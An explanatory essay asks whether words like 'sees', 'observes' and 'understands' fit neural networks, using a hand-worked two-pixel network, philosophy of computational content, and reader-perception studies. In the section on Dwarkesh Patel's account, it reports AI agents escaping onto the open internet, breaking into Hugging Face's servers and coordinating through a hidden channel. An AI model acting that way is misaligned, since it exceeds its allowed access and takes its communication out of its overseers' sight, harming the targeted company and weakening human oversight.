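# Observing, perceiving, recording, mimicking and understanding as descriptions of neural networks

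## What a trained network computes

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from a large set of numbers that an automatic procedure has tuned on examples. Today's chatbots, image generators and face-recognition software use such networks. People describe them with verbs already used for humans and animals, as in the typical sentence "The network saw thousands of cats and learned to recognise them." To judge that sentence, readers need to know what the network does with a picture, how training changes it, and what it later does with a picture that was not in its training examples.

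In 2012 a Google team found a unit that responded to cat faces in a network trained on stills from YouTube. Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, asked what such a network would learn if they were to "show it YouTube video for a week", and reported that it had "discovered" what a cat looked like. Scientific American went further in its headline, *YouTube Exposure Means Network Knows Cats*. Smithsonian Magazine's *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats* repeated Dean's remark that the network "basically invented the concept of a cat".

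### Layers of weighted sums

Mathematically, a network is a function: a rule that assigns an output to every input, where both are lists of numbers. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) puts it as "Numbers go in, and other numbers come out." The function consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and then applies a simple non-linear step to every result. For two layers, with the non-linear step left out at the end, the formula is

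f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, advises reading such a formula from the inside out. The first layer multiplies the input x by a table of weights W₁, adds the constants b₁, and applies the non-linear step σ to each resulting number separately. The second layer takes those numbers as its input. The word "weights" usually covers the constants too. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Larger networks repeat this pattern with more layers and more sums in each layer.

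A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the brightnesses of two neighbouring pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

The weights in the first layer are 1 and −1 for h₁, and −1 and 1 for h₂. Both weights in the second layer are 1, and all the constants are 0.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
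| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is large where brightness changes sharply between neighboring pixels and zero where it is constant. Many people would say the network "sees an edge".

The non-linear step matters even here, because without it the two sums cancel and the output is zero for every input. Other weights would not help. Zhao shows that stacked layers without a non-linear step collapse into a single weighted sum plus a constant: W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). Halfway between two inputs, a function of that form always returns the average of its outputs for those inputs. The input (0.5, 0.5) lies halfway between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so a function that returned 0.8 for both of those would also return 0.8 for (0.5, 0.5), where there is no edge.

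A ReLU network therefore divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a linear formula within each. The two-pixel network has two regions, one where the left pixel is brighter and one where the right pixel is. Its two flat pieces meet along the line x₁ = x₂, and together they give the exact absolute difference of any two inputs, including pairs nobody has tried. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) infers from this patchwork structure that a deep network "learns no law" and only sets flat pieces side by side, but the two-pixel network shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the structure alone. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, starts from the same formula and agrees that networks are "sophisticated curve fitters", but argues that they often achieve a kind of understanding. Whether Freeborn is right depends on more than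 the formula, which both papers accept.

### The same function with bank balances

Now let x₁ and x₂ be the balances of two bank accounts, in thousands of pounds. The inputs 0.9 and 0.1 again give 0.8, which is now a difference of £800. The weights and every intermediate number are the same as before, but nobody would say that the network sees an edge, or that it sees anything. Only the source of the inputs and the use somebody will make of the output have changed.

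The philosopher Egan, in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, distinguishes a mechanism's mathematical content from its cognitive content. Egan's main case is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which a mechanism computes a standard smoothing function from light intensities across the retina. The mechanism's inputs and outputs represent the arguments and values of this function. This is its mathematical content, and it stays the same in any organism or environment. Describing the output as representing an *edge* gives it cognitive content, which depends on how the mechanism fits into an organism and on the organism's surroundings. If the same mechanism served another capacity, theorists would assign its states other cognitive contents, and in some environments they might assign none. Egan therefore treats "edge" as a gloss on the theory. The gloss connects the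 mathematics to the ability that people wanted explained, and it is shorthand for facts about the environment, such as that sharp changes of intensity usually coincide with the boundaries of objects.

On this view, "absolute difference" belongs to the two-pixel function, while "edge" and "gap between accounts" belong to the function plus its setting. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, accepts the distinction but objects to calling the second kind of content a gloss. Someone whose visual system computes the pattern that spheres typically produce will cup a hand to pick the object up and expect it to roll on a slope. Matthen's point is that the person does this because they take the object for a sphere. His argument concerns animals, but it suggests a test for the two-pixel function, which is whether any later step treats its output as an edge. The bare function fails this test because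 no later step treats 0.8 as an edge. If the output were connected to a robot that stops whenever the number is high, so as not to drive off tables, "it detects edges" would be a much better description, although no weight would have changed.

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir doubts that even the mathematical description is independent of the setting. Shagrir's example is essentially an electronic gate that outputs a high voltage when at least one of its two inputs is high. The gate computes OR if high voltage stands for "true", but it computes AND if low voltage does, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. Which function explains a robot arm's movement depends on how the gate is connected to the arm and its sensors. This ambiguity is less of a problem for networks in software because programmers decide in advance which number each pattern of voltages stands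 for, but that convention is itself a fact about the gate's surroundings.

The system to be described is therefore often larger than the network. Freeborn uses the term "bridge principles" for the stable links between a model's numbers and something in the world, such as the steps that turn a scene into pixel values and the rule that turns an output into a verdict. Freeborn counts them as part of the system only if they are fixed at deployment and run automatically. An interpretation that an evaluator picks afterwards because it makes the outputs correct comes from outside the system.

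### How training sets the weights

A person chose the weights in the two-pixel network, but real networks have far too many to choose by hand, so training sets them. Training needs examples, often pairs of an input and a desired output, and a loss, a number that measures how far the actual output is from the desired one. A standard loss is half the squared difference between the two. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over all the examples small.

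Suppose the second-layer weight on h₁, called a, starts at 0.5 instead of 1. The example (0.9, 0.1), with desired output 0.8, gives h₁ = 0.8 and an output of 0.4, so the loss is ½ × 0.4² = 0.08. The slope of the loss with respect to a is (0.4 − 0.8) × 0.8 = −0.32, so raising a will lower the loss. The procedure moves a against the slope by a small step. With a step size of 0.5, a becomes 0.66, the output rises to 0.528 and the loss falls to about 0.037. The weight on h₂ does not change, because h₂ was 0 for this example and the weight therefore had no effect on the output. Training a large network means repeating this for all the weights at once, over many examples. The backpropagation algorithm computes the slopes, working backwards from the output layer to avoid repeating calculations.

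The 2012 network was trained in much the same way, but without labels. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes the training. The researchers took one 200 × 200 pixel frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The loss compared each layer's input with a reconstruction of that input, and included a term that favoured grouping related units together. A thousand machines adjusted about a billion weights over three days, in steps of 100 images. So it is true that nobody told the network what a cat was. The researchers used the label "cat" only after training, when they ran labelled pictures through the network and looked for the unit whose activity best separated cat faces from other images, trying 20 thresholds for each unit. The best unit was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no cat".

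That is weak evidence that the network "invented the concept of a cat". But the team's experiment with faces suggests that the unit's selectivity was not an accident of the test. The best face unit reached 81.7%. When Le and colleagues removed the training images in which a face detector had found a face and trained again, the best unit dropped to 72.5%, about the level of a simple linear filter. The faces in the data had shaped the weights, even though no one had labeled them.

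When a trained network is used, its weights normally stay fixed. Quanta Magazine's *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean* says that current models, unlike humans, can integrate new information only during training. A chatbot's answer can, however, depend on something the user wrote an hour ago, but only because the software around the network puts the earlier conversation into the input again. The conversation does not change the network itself.

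The sentence about the cats mixes the two phases. "Learned" refers to training and "recognise" to application, but "saw" could refer to either. The difference matters because a picture changes the weights slightly in training but not at all in application. Whether such a change can amount to a record of the picture is a separate question.

### Activations, words and images

In both phases, an input changes the activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. In the two-pixel network, these are h₁ and h₂. Plotted as a point (h₁, h₂), the activations for the input (0.9, 0.1) lie at (0.8, 0), those for its mirror image (0.1, 0.9) at (0, 0.8), and those for every evenly lit pair at (0, 0). This plane is a very small representation space. A point's position shows which side is brighter, information that the final output discards, but does not show the overall level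 of brightness. Since h₁ carries information about the input and the next layer uses it, h₁ counts as a representation in a loose working sense, though stricter theories have further requirements.

Real representation spaces have thousands of dimensions, and distances in them can be informative. Quanta Magazine explains that in a trained language model, the point for "dog" is closer to the point for "puppy" than to the one for "risotto".

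A language model is a network whose input is text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The layers then transform these lists, mixing in information from other tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. To write a paragraph, the software repeatedly picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. During the main phase of training, the loss is low when the network gave a high probability to the token that actually followed. Further training usually turns the network into an assistant. The model card *Gemma 4 31B* describes one of Google's 2026 models, which has 30 layers, a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, room for 256,000 tokens of input, and 25.2 billion weights, of which it uses 3.8 billion at a time.

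A vision-language model also takes images. In the common design, described in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), an image encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, a projector converts these to the format of text tokens, and the language model processes image and text tokens as one sequence. The encoder usually begins by cutting the picture into small square patches. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, it then flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies the list by a table of weights. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896 × 896 pixel picture into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens.

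Some newer models drop the encoder. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the 12-billion-weight Gemma 4 multiplies each patch of 48 × 48 pixels, in three colours, by a single matrix and adds numbers that mark the patch's position. It takes in sound almost as directly, as 640 numbers for every 40 milliseconds. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) reports that all of these end up in the same 3,840-dimensional space as the text tokens. A patch of fur and the word "fur" then pass through the same layers, with the same weights. The model therefore has no separate visual system to support the claim that it sees pictures but merely processes text.

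Current systems also fetch many of their own inputs. A language model's output can be a command, such as a web search or a mouse click. The surrounding software carries out the command, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on searching and operating a computer in this way, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a later model that can work on engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. The weights can stay fixed throughout, but the network's outputs now help determine its inputs. Even the two-pixel function could work this way. If a motor turned its camera until the output was as high as possible, the camera would come to rest on an edge.

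The formula alone justifies saying that the two-pixel network computes an absolute difference. If a camera is attached, we can also say that the network responds to contrast, and if a robot then acts on the result, that it detects edges. "Sees", "observes", "records", "mimics" and "understands" each require something different beyond this. What facts about a network's training, its connections to the world or its behaviour in new conditions would justify using them?

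## The argument that mental words mislead, and how readers respond to them

The dispute over such words is almost as old as neural networks. In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a forerunner of today's networks. The simplest perceptron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. At the demonstration, a computer learned in about fifty trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. A perceptron can do this with a threshold of 0 and a weight of 1 for every point on the left half of the card and −1 for every point on the right half. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

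The perceptron's name comes from "perception". *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (Floridi and Nobre, 2024) lists "perception" among the terms that artificial intelligence borrowed from the sciences of mind and brain, along with "neuron", "memory" and "stimulus".

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers named parts of their programs after mental abilities, and he called such names "wishful mnemonics". *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes the central passage. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, above all the researcher. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

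If a programmer names the two-pixel function SEE_EDGE, it looks like part of a visual system even when it is subtracting bank balances. With the name G0034, anyone who thinks the function sees edges has to point to something other than its name, such as a camera or a robot that stops at the edge of a table. McDermott's rule only sets a burden of proof. G0034 may still implement part of understanding, and a researcher who shows that it does can restore the old name.

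### Four premises

McDermott was writing for programmers. Critics now address journalists, lawmakers and the public, and for them the argument needs more steps:

1. In ordinary use, the word licenses an inference.
2. The inference is false of neural networks.
3. Readers draw it anyway.
4. The harm that follows is greater than the cost of other wording.

If a child has seen thousands of cats, we can infer that the cats looked some way to her, that she could describe one or two of them, and that she would recognize a cat from behind. Readers of the sentence "The network saw thousands of cats" might infer any of these things about the network. If one of them is false, readers believe it, and their mistake does more harm than a longer sentence would, writers should instead say "researchers adjusted the weights using pictures of cats."

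The argument works only if all four premises hold for the same word and the same inference. The phrase "computer memory" is harmless because nobody takes it to mean that a computer recalls its past as a person does. "The car refuses to start" implies that the car has a will, and a child might even believe this, but the belief does no harm.

Critics often assert that all the inferences people draw from mental words are false, and this claim most needs testing word by word. "Records" implies that someone could recover what was recorded. "Perceives" suggests, among other things, that the system registers a white wall as white under a yellow lamp. "Understands" suggests that it will cope when the problem changes. Each inference needs a different experiment, and a network could pass one and fail another. A single word can also invite several inferences, some true and some false. For example, a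 network might recognize a cat from behind yet contain no trace of any particular cat.

### The case against the words

Bender, a linguist, and Inie, who studies how people use technology, make the broadest case. They hold that human-like descriptions oversell the systems, encourage misplaced trust and let developers escape responsibility. One of their best examples is the verb "ignore". Someone who writes that a chatbot ignored an instruction implies that it could have paid attention. A user who believes this will probably repeat the instruction more firmly. But the software may have cut the instruction because the conversation had become too long for the model's input, and then firmer wording won't help unless the user also restores the instruction.

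Other items on Bender and Inie's list are weaker, such as "the model creates realistic video" and the statement that AI systems need more power every year. People say that a printer produces pages and a furnace needs gas without taking either for a person. Words like these don't imply a mind, so the argument that mental words mislead doesn't apply to them. Bender and Inie's real objection to such sentences is that they leave out the people who build and use the system, which has more to do with grammar and politics than with psychology.

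Floridi and Nobre explain that a new science has more to describe than it has words for, so it borrows words from neighbouring fields, and those words keep some of their old associations. For example, once researchers had called fitting a model to data "learning", it seemed natural to speak of "unlearning" too, and to compare language models with children, a line of work that Floridi and Nobre suspect is partly misguided. "Attention" has moved further from its original meaning. In psychology it means giving priority to the signals that matter for what an animal is doing, whereas in a language model it is a calculation of how much weight each word in the input should get. Floridi and Nobre call the similarities "superficial and negligible". That seems too severe, because in both cases some information gets more influence than the rest, and it is worth asking how far the similarity goes beyond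 that.

Floridi and Nobre also quote John McCarthy's account, from a debate in 1973, of how the field got its name. McCarthy had earlier collected papers under the sober title "Automata Studies" and was disappointed that few of them had anything to do with human-level intelligence. When he needed money for a summer study in 1956, he called the subject "artificial intelligence" so as not to fly "any false flags". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon instead tried "complex information processing", which McCarthy thought was very neutral but failed to identify the field, since anyone could say that their information was complex too. Floridi and Nobre treat McCarthy's choice as a marketing move, but his objection to the alternative is also an early example of how a neutral term can be too vague.

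The harms are clearest in law and procurement. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (Brookings, 2026) recommends replacing "AI verifies identity" with a sentence that names the contractor who deploys the face-matching algorithm, the developer who trained it, the training data and the thresholds. Someone the system wrongly turns away then knows whom to complain about. The paper also recommends reserving "decide" for people and institutions whose acts have legal or material effects, and using "detect", "classify", "score" or "rank" for software. In procurement, a purchaser who asks for a system that can "see an apple" specifies less than one who states the image conditions, the performance threshold and the tolerance for error.

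This is good advice whether or not networks can see. A contract for human fruit inspectors, who certainly see apples, would also need an error rate, because "sees" is too vague for a specification even when it is true.

A 2026 study from Simon Fraser University in Canada calls the industry's use of language "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting". The researchers believe that companies use misleading and abstract terms to obscure harms and avoid scrutiny, according to the university's *‘Glosslighting’ the public* (2026). For example, "hallucination" makes false information look like a simple human slip rather than a systemic error for which a company should answer. But the study's table of harmful terms also includes "the cloud", "scaling", "responsible AI" and "smart city". Most of the entries concern euphemism and advertising, so even if the researchers are right about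 all of them, giving up mental verbs would remove only a small part of the problem, because a company can avoid responsibility as easily by blaming "an automated process" as by saying "the AI decided".

### Replies, and a quarrel about civilisations

These arguments had their most public test on 29 August 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a "plain English" account of a security failure. OpenAI's agents had reached the open internet and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Patel told it as the story of three "civilizations" that rose and fell in turn, and called two of the agents Philip and Alexander. Hurley (2026) reports in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* that agents in the story "wanted" and "discovered" things and "became giddy with excitement". The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading". According to Gizmodo's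 *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, he was concerned that it could distract readers from the lax containment that had let the agents out. He also thought some readers might conclude that the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights.

Patel answered in an addendum, which Gizmodo quotes. More than a thousand agents had formed a secret communication channel, organised themselves into hierarchies and pursued shared goals. Patel saw no value in refusing to use the language of intention and motivation when "a behavior is impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

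The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a similar position decades earlier. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe his "intentional stance" as the strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, which for some systems is the most effective way to predict and explain what they do. A chess computer is the standard example. Nobody can predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits, and hardly anyone could by working through its program. But a player who assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. In Dennett's view, a system does have beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough variety, and there is no further hidden fact to check.

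If Dennett is right, many of the inferences that critics call false are true. People who assume that the program wants to win can successfully predict its moves. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that the same was true in the Hugging Face incident. On this account, people who thought of the agents as broadly human-like could explain the cooperation, hierarchy, self-sacrifice and occasional refusals without any further theory, while people who thought of them as mere programs needed a new theory for each. Goedecke does not think this commits anyone to a view about the agents' inner states, since we also say that Amazon "wants" something without crediting the company with feelings. Marginal Revolution's *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026) rejects AI sentience as a category error, but largely agrees that a mental picture of "guys living in computers" will prepare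 people better for the future than avoiding anthropomorphism at all costs.

The argument from prediction would be stronger if both sides had written down their predictions beforehand, because cooperation is easy to explain after a thousand agents have cooperated. The rival description also predicts cooperation better than Goedecke allows. We should expect a program that has absorbed the patterns of human writing to produce human-like cooperation. In 2025, Goedecke's first reason for expecting AI systems to act in human-like ways was that they are trained on human text.

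The intentional stance supports some of Patel's words better than others. From "the agents coordinated through a hidden channel", a security team can correctly infer that stopping one agent may not stop the others, which is useful to know. "Giddy with excitement" is based on messages written in capitals, and it is hard to say what else it would lead anyone to expect. "Self-sacrifice" correctly suggests that an agent may do something that ends its own run if this helps the rest, but it also implies that the agent had something to lose, which needs separate evidence. Saying that the two-pixel function "wants to find edges" adds no predictions to those the formula already gives.

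Patel also wrote that such language seemed "entirely natural" to anyone who read the agents' messages. This is poor evidence that the language is apt, because people take up the intentional stance very readily. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people who watched triangles and circles move about on a screen described a chase, a conflict and an escape. They also cite ELIZA, an early chatbot to which users attributed empathy because of superficial cues. The stance should be judged by whether it then predicts anything.

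Another reply is that borrowed words mislead at first but lose their old meaning with use. Floridi and Nobre, despite their criticism, end up close to this view. Their example is "alcohol", from an Arabic word for a fine metallic powder used as eyeliner. Alchemists extended the word to the refined essence of any substance, and later speakers narrowed it to the essence of fermented grain or fruit. The word no longer makes people think of eyeliner. Floridi and Nobre think that, as knowledge advances, AI's vocabulary will adjust in the same way. They consider deliberate reform hopeless and compare it to swimming against a current. Bender and Inie use the same image but recommend swimming upstream. Some of the adjustment has already happened. Brookings grants that "agent" had a precise meaning in early AI research, where it was a system that selects actions to optimise a performance measure,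 and that "memory" simply meant stored state.

A word loses its old meaning first among the people who use it every day, so newspaper readers may still be misled by it. Specialists may be misled too. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) reports, from hundreds of thousands of computer science articles, that anthropomorphic terms are common in research on language models and becoming more so. The paper links these terms to assumptions that shape research, such as the assumption that a model must use natural language for reasoning tasks. No technical definition of "reasoning" requires that. If the paper is right, researchers took the assumption from the ordinary word, which is the self-deception that McDermott warned about.

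People can also be biased in the other direction and underrate machines. The philosopher Cameron Buckner points out that people often compare animals and machines with an inflated picture of human performance, and so demand from them what humans don't manage either. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two further ways of underrating a language model. An evaluator may take a failure as proof that the model lacks an ability when the cause was incidental, such as a confusing instruction. Or the evaluator may dismiss a success because the model does the task differently from humans. Someone who says that a network cannot recognise cats because it only multiplies and adds is making this second mistake, and overlooks that a cell-by-cell description of the brain would not mention recognition either.

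Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, raised a practical version of this point during the quarrel over Patel's essay. Hurley quotes his warning about "insufficient anthropomorphism," in which people who think of these systems only as tools take them to be more passive and less capable than they are. That error is dangerous for anyone who has to contain such a system, but the warning has no bearing on whether Patel's agents were giddy. Arguments about bias remove some bad reasons for denying that a system has an ability, but the ability still has to be tested.

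### What readers do with the words

Almost everyone in this dispute assumes that mental words easily influence readers. Researchers have begun to test that assumption, and the results so far fit poorly with the critics' argument.

News readers may not see mental words applied to AI very often. Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues, in *Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence*, searched a corpus of more than 20 billion words of English-language news for mental verbs with "AI" or "ChatGPT" as their subject, and found few. The most frequent verb with "AI" was "needs", with 661 instances, and the most frequent with "ChatGPT" was "knows", with 32. Many instances of "needs" described a requirement rather than a mental state, as when a car needs petrol. This result contrasts with the survey of computer science articles, and news writers may be more careful than researchers. But the count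 leaves out nouns such as "hallucination", and it cannot show how readers interpret the mental uses that remain.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between fictitious products in eight pairs, such as two recommender systems or two drones. Each product had a human-like and a plain description, both under 80 words. In every pair, one product was randomly given its human-like description and the other its plain one. Participants chose which product they would sooner trust for their own use, or which would give its users better output. If human-like wording creates trust, they should choose the products described that way clearly more than half the time. They did so in 2,544 of 4,985 choices about personal trust and 2,529 of 4,968 about quality of output. Both are about 51%, and neither differs reliably from an even split.

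The study sorted the human-like wording into four types: words for thinking, such as "know" and "believe"; words for acting, such as "monitor" and "choose"; biological metaphors; and words for communicating, such as "ask" and "tell". Words for thinking had a small overall advantage on personal trust (p = 0.02), but it came entirely from the first of two rounds, in which participants chose the human-like version 56.5% of the time. In the second round, Inie and colleagues moved the words for thinking to different products, and the figure fell to 49.8%. The recommender systems and personal assistants that had done well with words for thinking now did well with words for acting, so the advantage may have had more to do with those products than with mental words.

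Bender and Inie both co-wrote the study, and its null result is more convincing because they are critics of the language. However, the measure was weak, because none of the products existed and participants often explained that they distrusted both and had picked the one that seemed less bad.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts and wider questions. Participants read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems. The researchers edited the excerpts on each topic into two versions with the same content. In the language-model excerpts, one version stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other had "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about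 who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers had 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test.

The wording made no substantial difference. A statistical analysis that weighs the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none favoured no immediate effect or a small one. People's opinions could still be changed, since a further group of 97 shifted their views substantially after reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They also used more anthropomorphic language when the researchers asked them to describe a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues cite another null result, by Dorsch and Deroy in 2025, and note that their own study does not rule out effects that build up over months of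 reading.

The study is also limited because its main questions concern opinions about responsibility, jobs and safety, which are only indirectly related to the inference at issue. A reader could easily come to believe that a model thinks without changing their view about the future of teachers. In a more direct experiment, researchers would tell one group that a car's software "sees pedestrians" and another that it "labels regions of the image as pedestrians", then ask both whether the car would stop for someone in a carnival costume. If the first group were more confident that it would, this would be direct evidence that the wording leads readers to the misleading inference.

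Blame is the only outcome for which there is some evidence that wording has an effect, and that evidence is not robust. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice had put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on "what it knew" and "made an error". In the other, a company had designed the system to provide advice, and Dr. A.I. had generated a dangerous recommendation. The students rated the responsibility of the AI and of the company from 1 to 100. The AI's average was 49.9 when it was presented as an agent and 49.1 when it was presented as an instrument. The company's averages were 72.1 and 69.3, so it received slightly more blame when the AI was presented as an agent,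 whereas critics fear it would receive less.

Petersen and Almor argue that averages are a poor guide here because many ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100, so they fitted a regression model suited to such data. In this model, students with little experience of AI blamed the AI more when the story presented it as an agent (p = 0.032), while experienced students did not. The company received less blame in the agent version. Critics predict this pattern, and Petersen and Almor interpret it to mean that experience protects people from the framing. But the shift of blame away from the company was stronger among the experienced students, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The effect appears only in the model, in a sample of 122, and should be replicated before it is used to guide policy. The two stories also differ in who acts as well as in mental vocabulary, so the experiment cannot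 separate the effect of a word like "knew" from that of a phrase like "made an error".

Two earlier studies that Petersen and Almor describe test the inference more directly. In one, factory workers perceived a robot as more human-like when they read that "Paul" waits patiently during the lunch break than when they read that "UR-5" is switched to idle mode. The other study, which used a somewhat different method, found no such effect among technology students. If wording matters most to people who know least about the technology, general samples may dilute its effect.

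Other experiments concern how people judge a machine once they see it as human-like. *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, an experimental paper from 2024, reports that perceiving a mind in an AI makes people blame it more. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an assistant with either one or three visible functions. Participants who found the assistant more human-like also tended to think it more benevolent. After the researchers controlled for how intelligent it seemed, human-likeness had no reliable link with judgements of its ability. This is a correlation, and the study varied the assistant's display, not the words used to describe it. Still, it raises the possibility that critics worry about the wrong inference, because someone who reads about a friendly, understanding assistant may overrate its goodwill more than its competence.

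Some mental words plausibly mislead some readers, but it is unproven that such words mislead readers in general. The best-controlled studies find that reading a mildly reworded text once changes very little.

### Substitutes and style rules

If the harm is uncertain, a lot depends on what the alternatives cost. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, offer a list of replacements, some of which appear here:

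| Usual wording | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| speech recognition | automatic transcription |
| image recognition | image labeling |
| hallucination | undesirable output |
| goal | success condition |
| chatbot | conversation simulator |
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

"Automatic transcription" is a clear improvement because it is just as short and describes the output. "Image labeling" suits a network that picks from a list of labels, but not Google's 2012 network, in which one unit responded to cat faces before anyone had labeled that unit, or a phone that unlocks for its owner's face. "Undesirable output" loses information because it covers insults, needless refusals and invented drug doses. A hospital needs to know how often the system invents doses, so "false statement" would be more useful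 there.

Bender and Inie defend "undesirable output" by arguing that desirable and undesirable text do not differ fundamentally on the system's side. That is a claim about what happens inside a network. An experiment could refute it, so a choice of vocabulary should not settle it in advance. "Conversation simulator" has a similar fault. McDermott objected to the name UNDERSTAND because using it meant assuming that a program understood before the researcher had investigated whether it did. Calling a system a "simulator" likewise assumes that it does not understand. As for "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", its inventors recommend it partly for its "suitably gross" acronym, PUSM, and invite better suggestions.

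The drawbacks of removing human-like language can also be very small. When Hou and colleagues removed it from an article on recommendation systems, "smart engines which make predictions" became sets of algorithms that "companies use to make predictions". The new version is a little longer, but it makes clear who is doing the predicting.

News organisations need rules that reporters can apply quickly. On 23 September 2026 the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, posted a reminder that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and that writers should avoid language that gives them human characteristics. In PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules*, the grammar writer Mignon Fogarty relays earlier AP advice not to give AI a human name, gendered pronouns, feelings or intentions. The rule on names is hard to follow for products whose makers have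 already given them human names, such as Claude.

*AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collects the objections to the September post. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make confident metaphysical claims. Shevlin observed that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and that people routinely use mental language without meaning it literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that AI systems clearly think and understand, and that any definition of thinking is bad if it excludes a system able to solve a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. All three work for companies that build these systems, and Landymore is impatient with them.

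Rozenshtein's objection is the strongest. The post treats four verbs as raising one question, but "feel" and "understand" need different evidence. Solving a Millennium Problem bears on whether a system understands mathematics but has no obvious bearing on whether it feels anything, so Ball's example counts against only part of the AP's sentence. Shevlin's distinction between using a word and believing it also helps the AP's case. An editor with no view on whether machines understand can still ask reporters to avoid "understands" because readers won't know which sense the reporter means. If the AP had given that reason, it would not have needed to make claims about minds.

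The AP's advice on what to write has drawn less attention than its advice on what to avoid, but is more useful. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), reporters should say what a system does and how well it does it, name its makers, and say whom it could affect. In 2012 a reporter who followed this advice could have replaced the headline that a network "knows cats" with one saying that a unit in a Google team's network distinguished cat faces from other pictures. The reporter could have added that the unit was right only ten percentage points more often than a program that always answered "no cat".

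## What "observing" means and when a network does it

Scientists have long applied the verb "observe" to equipment. *Technology-Mediated Observation* (Mosterín, 1998) examines an article that describes the instruments of the Compton satellite, an orbiting gamma-ray observatory, as observing, seeing, studying and discovering. Readers probably don't take this to mean that the satellite was curious. But in ordinary use, according to Mosterín, to observe something is to watch it attentively, which does suggest a curious subject. A birdwatcher observes a heron in this sense when she keeps her binoculars on it to find out where it nests.

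Research on neural networks adds two technical senses of "observation", a data point in statistics and a signal that an agent receives in a decision model. "The network observed a cat" could therefore refer to a row in a table, a signal, a detection by an instrument or an act of attentive watching, and each reading supports different inferences.

### Data points and signals

In statistics, an observation is the entry for one unit in a data set, such as one patient's age, weight and blood pressure. The 10 million video frames used to train Google's 2012 network, part of which came to respond to cats, were 10 million observations. The count would be the same whether a network trained on them once, five times or never.

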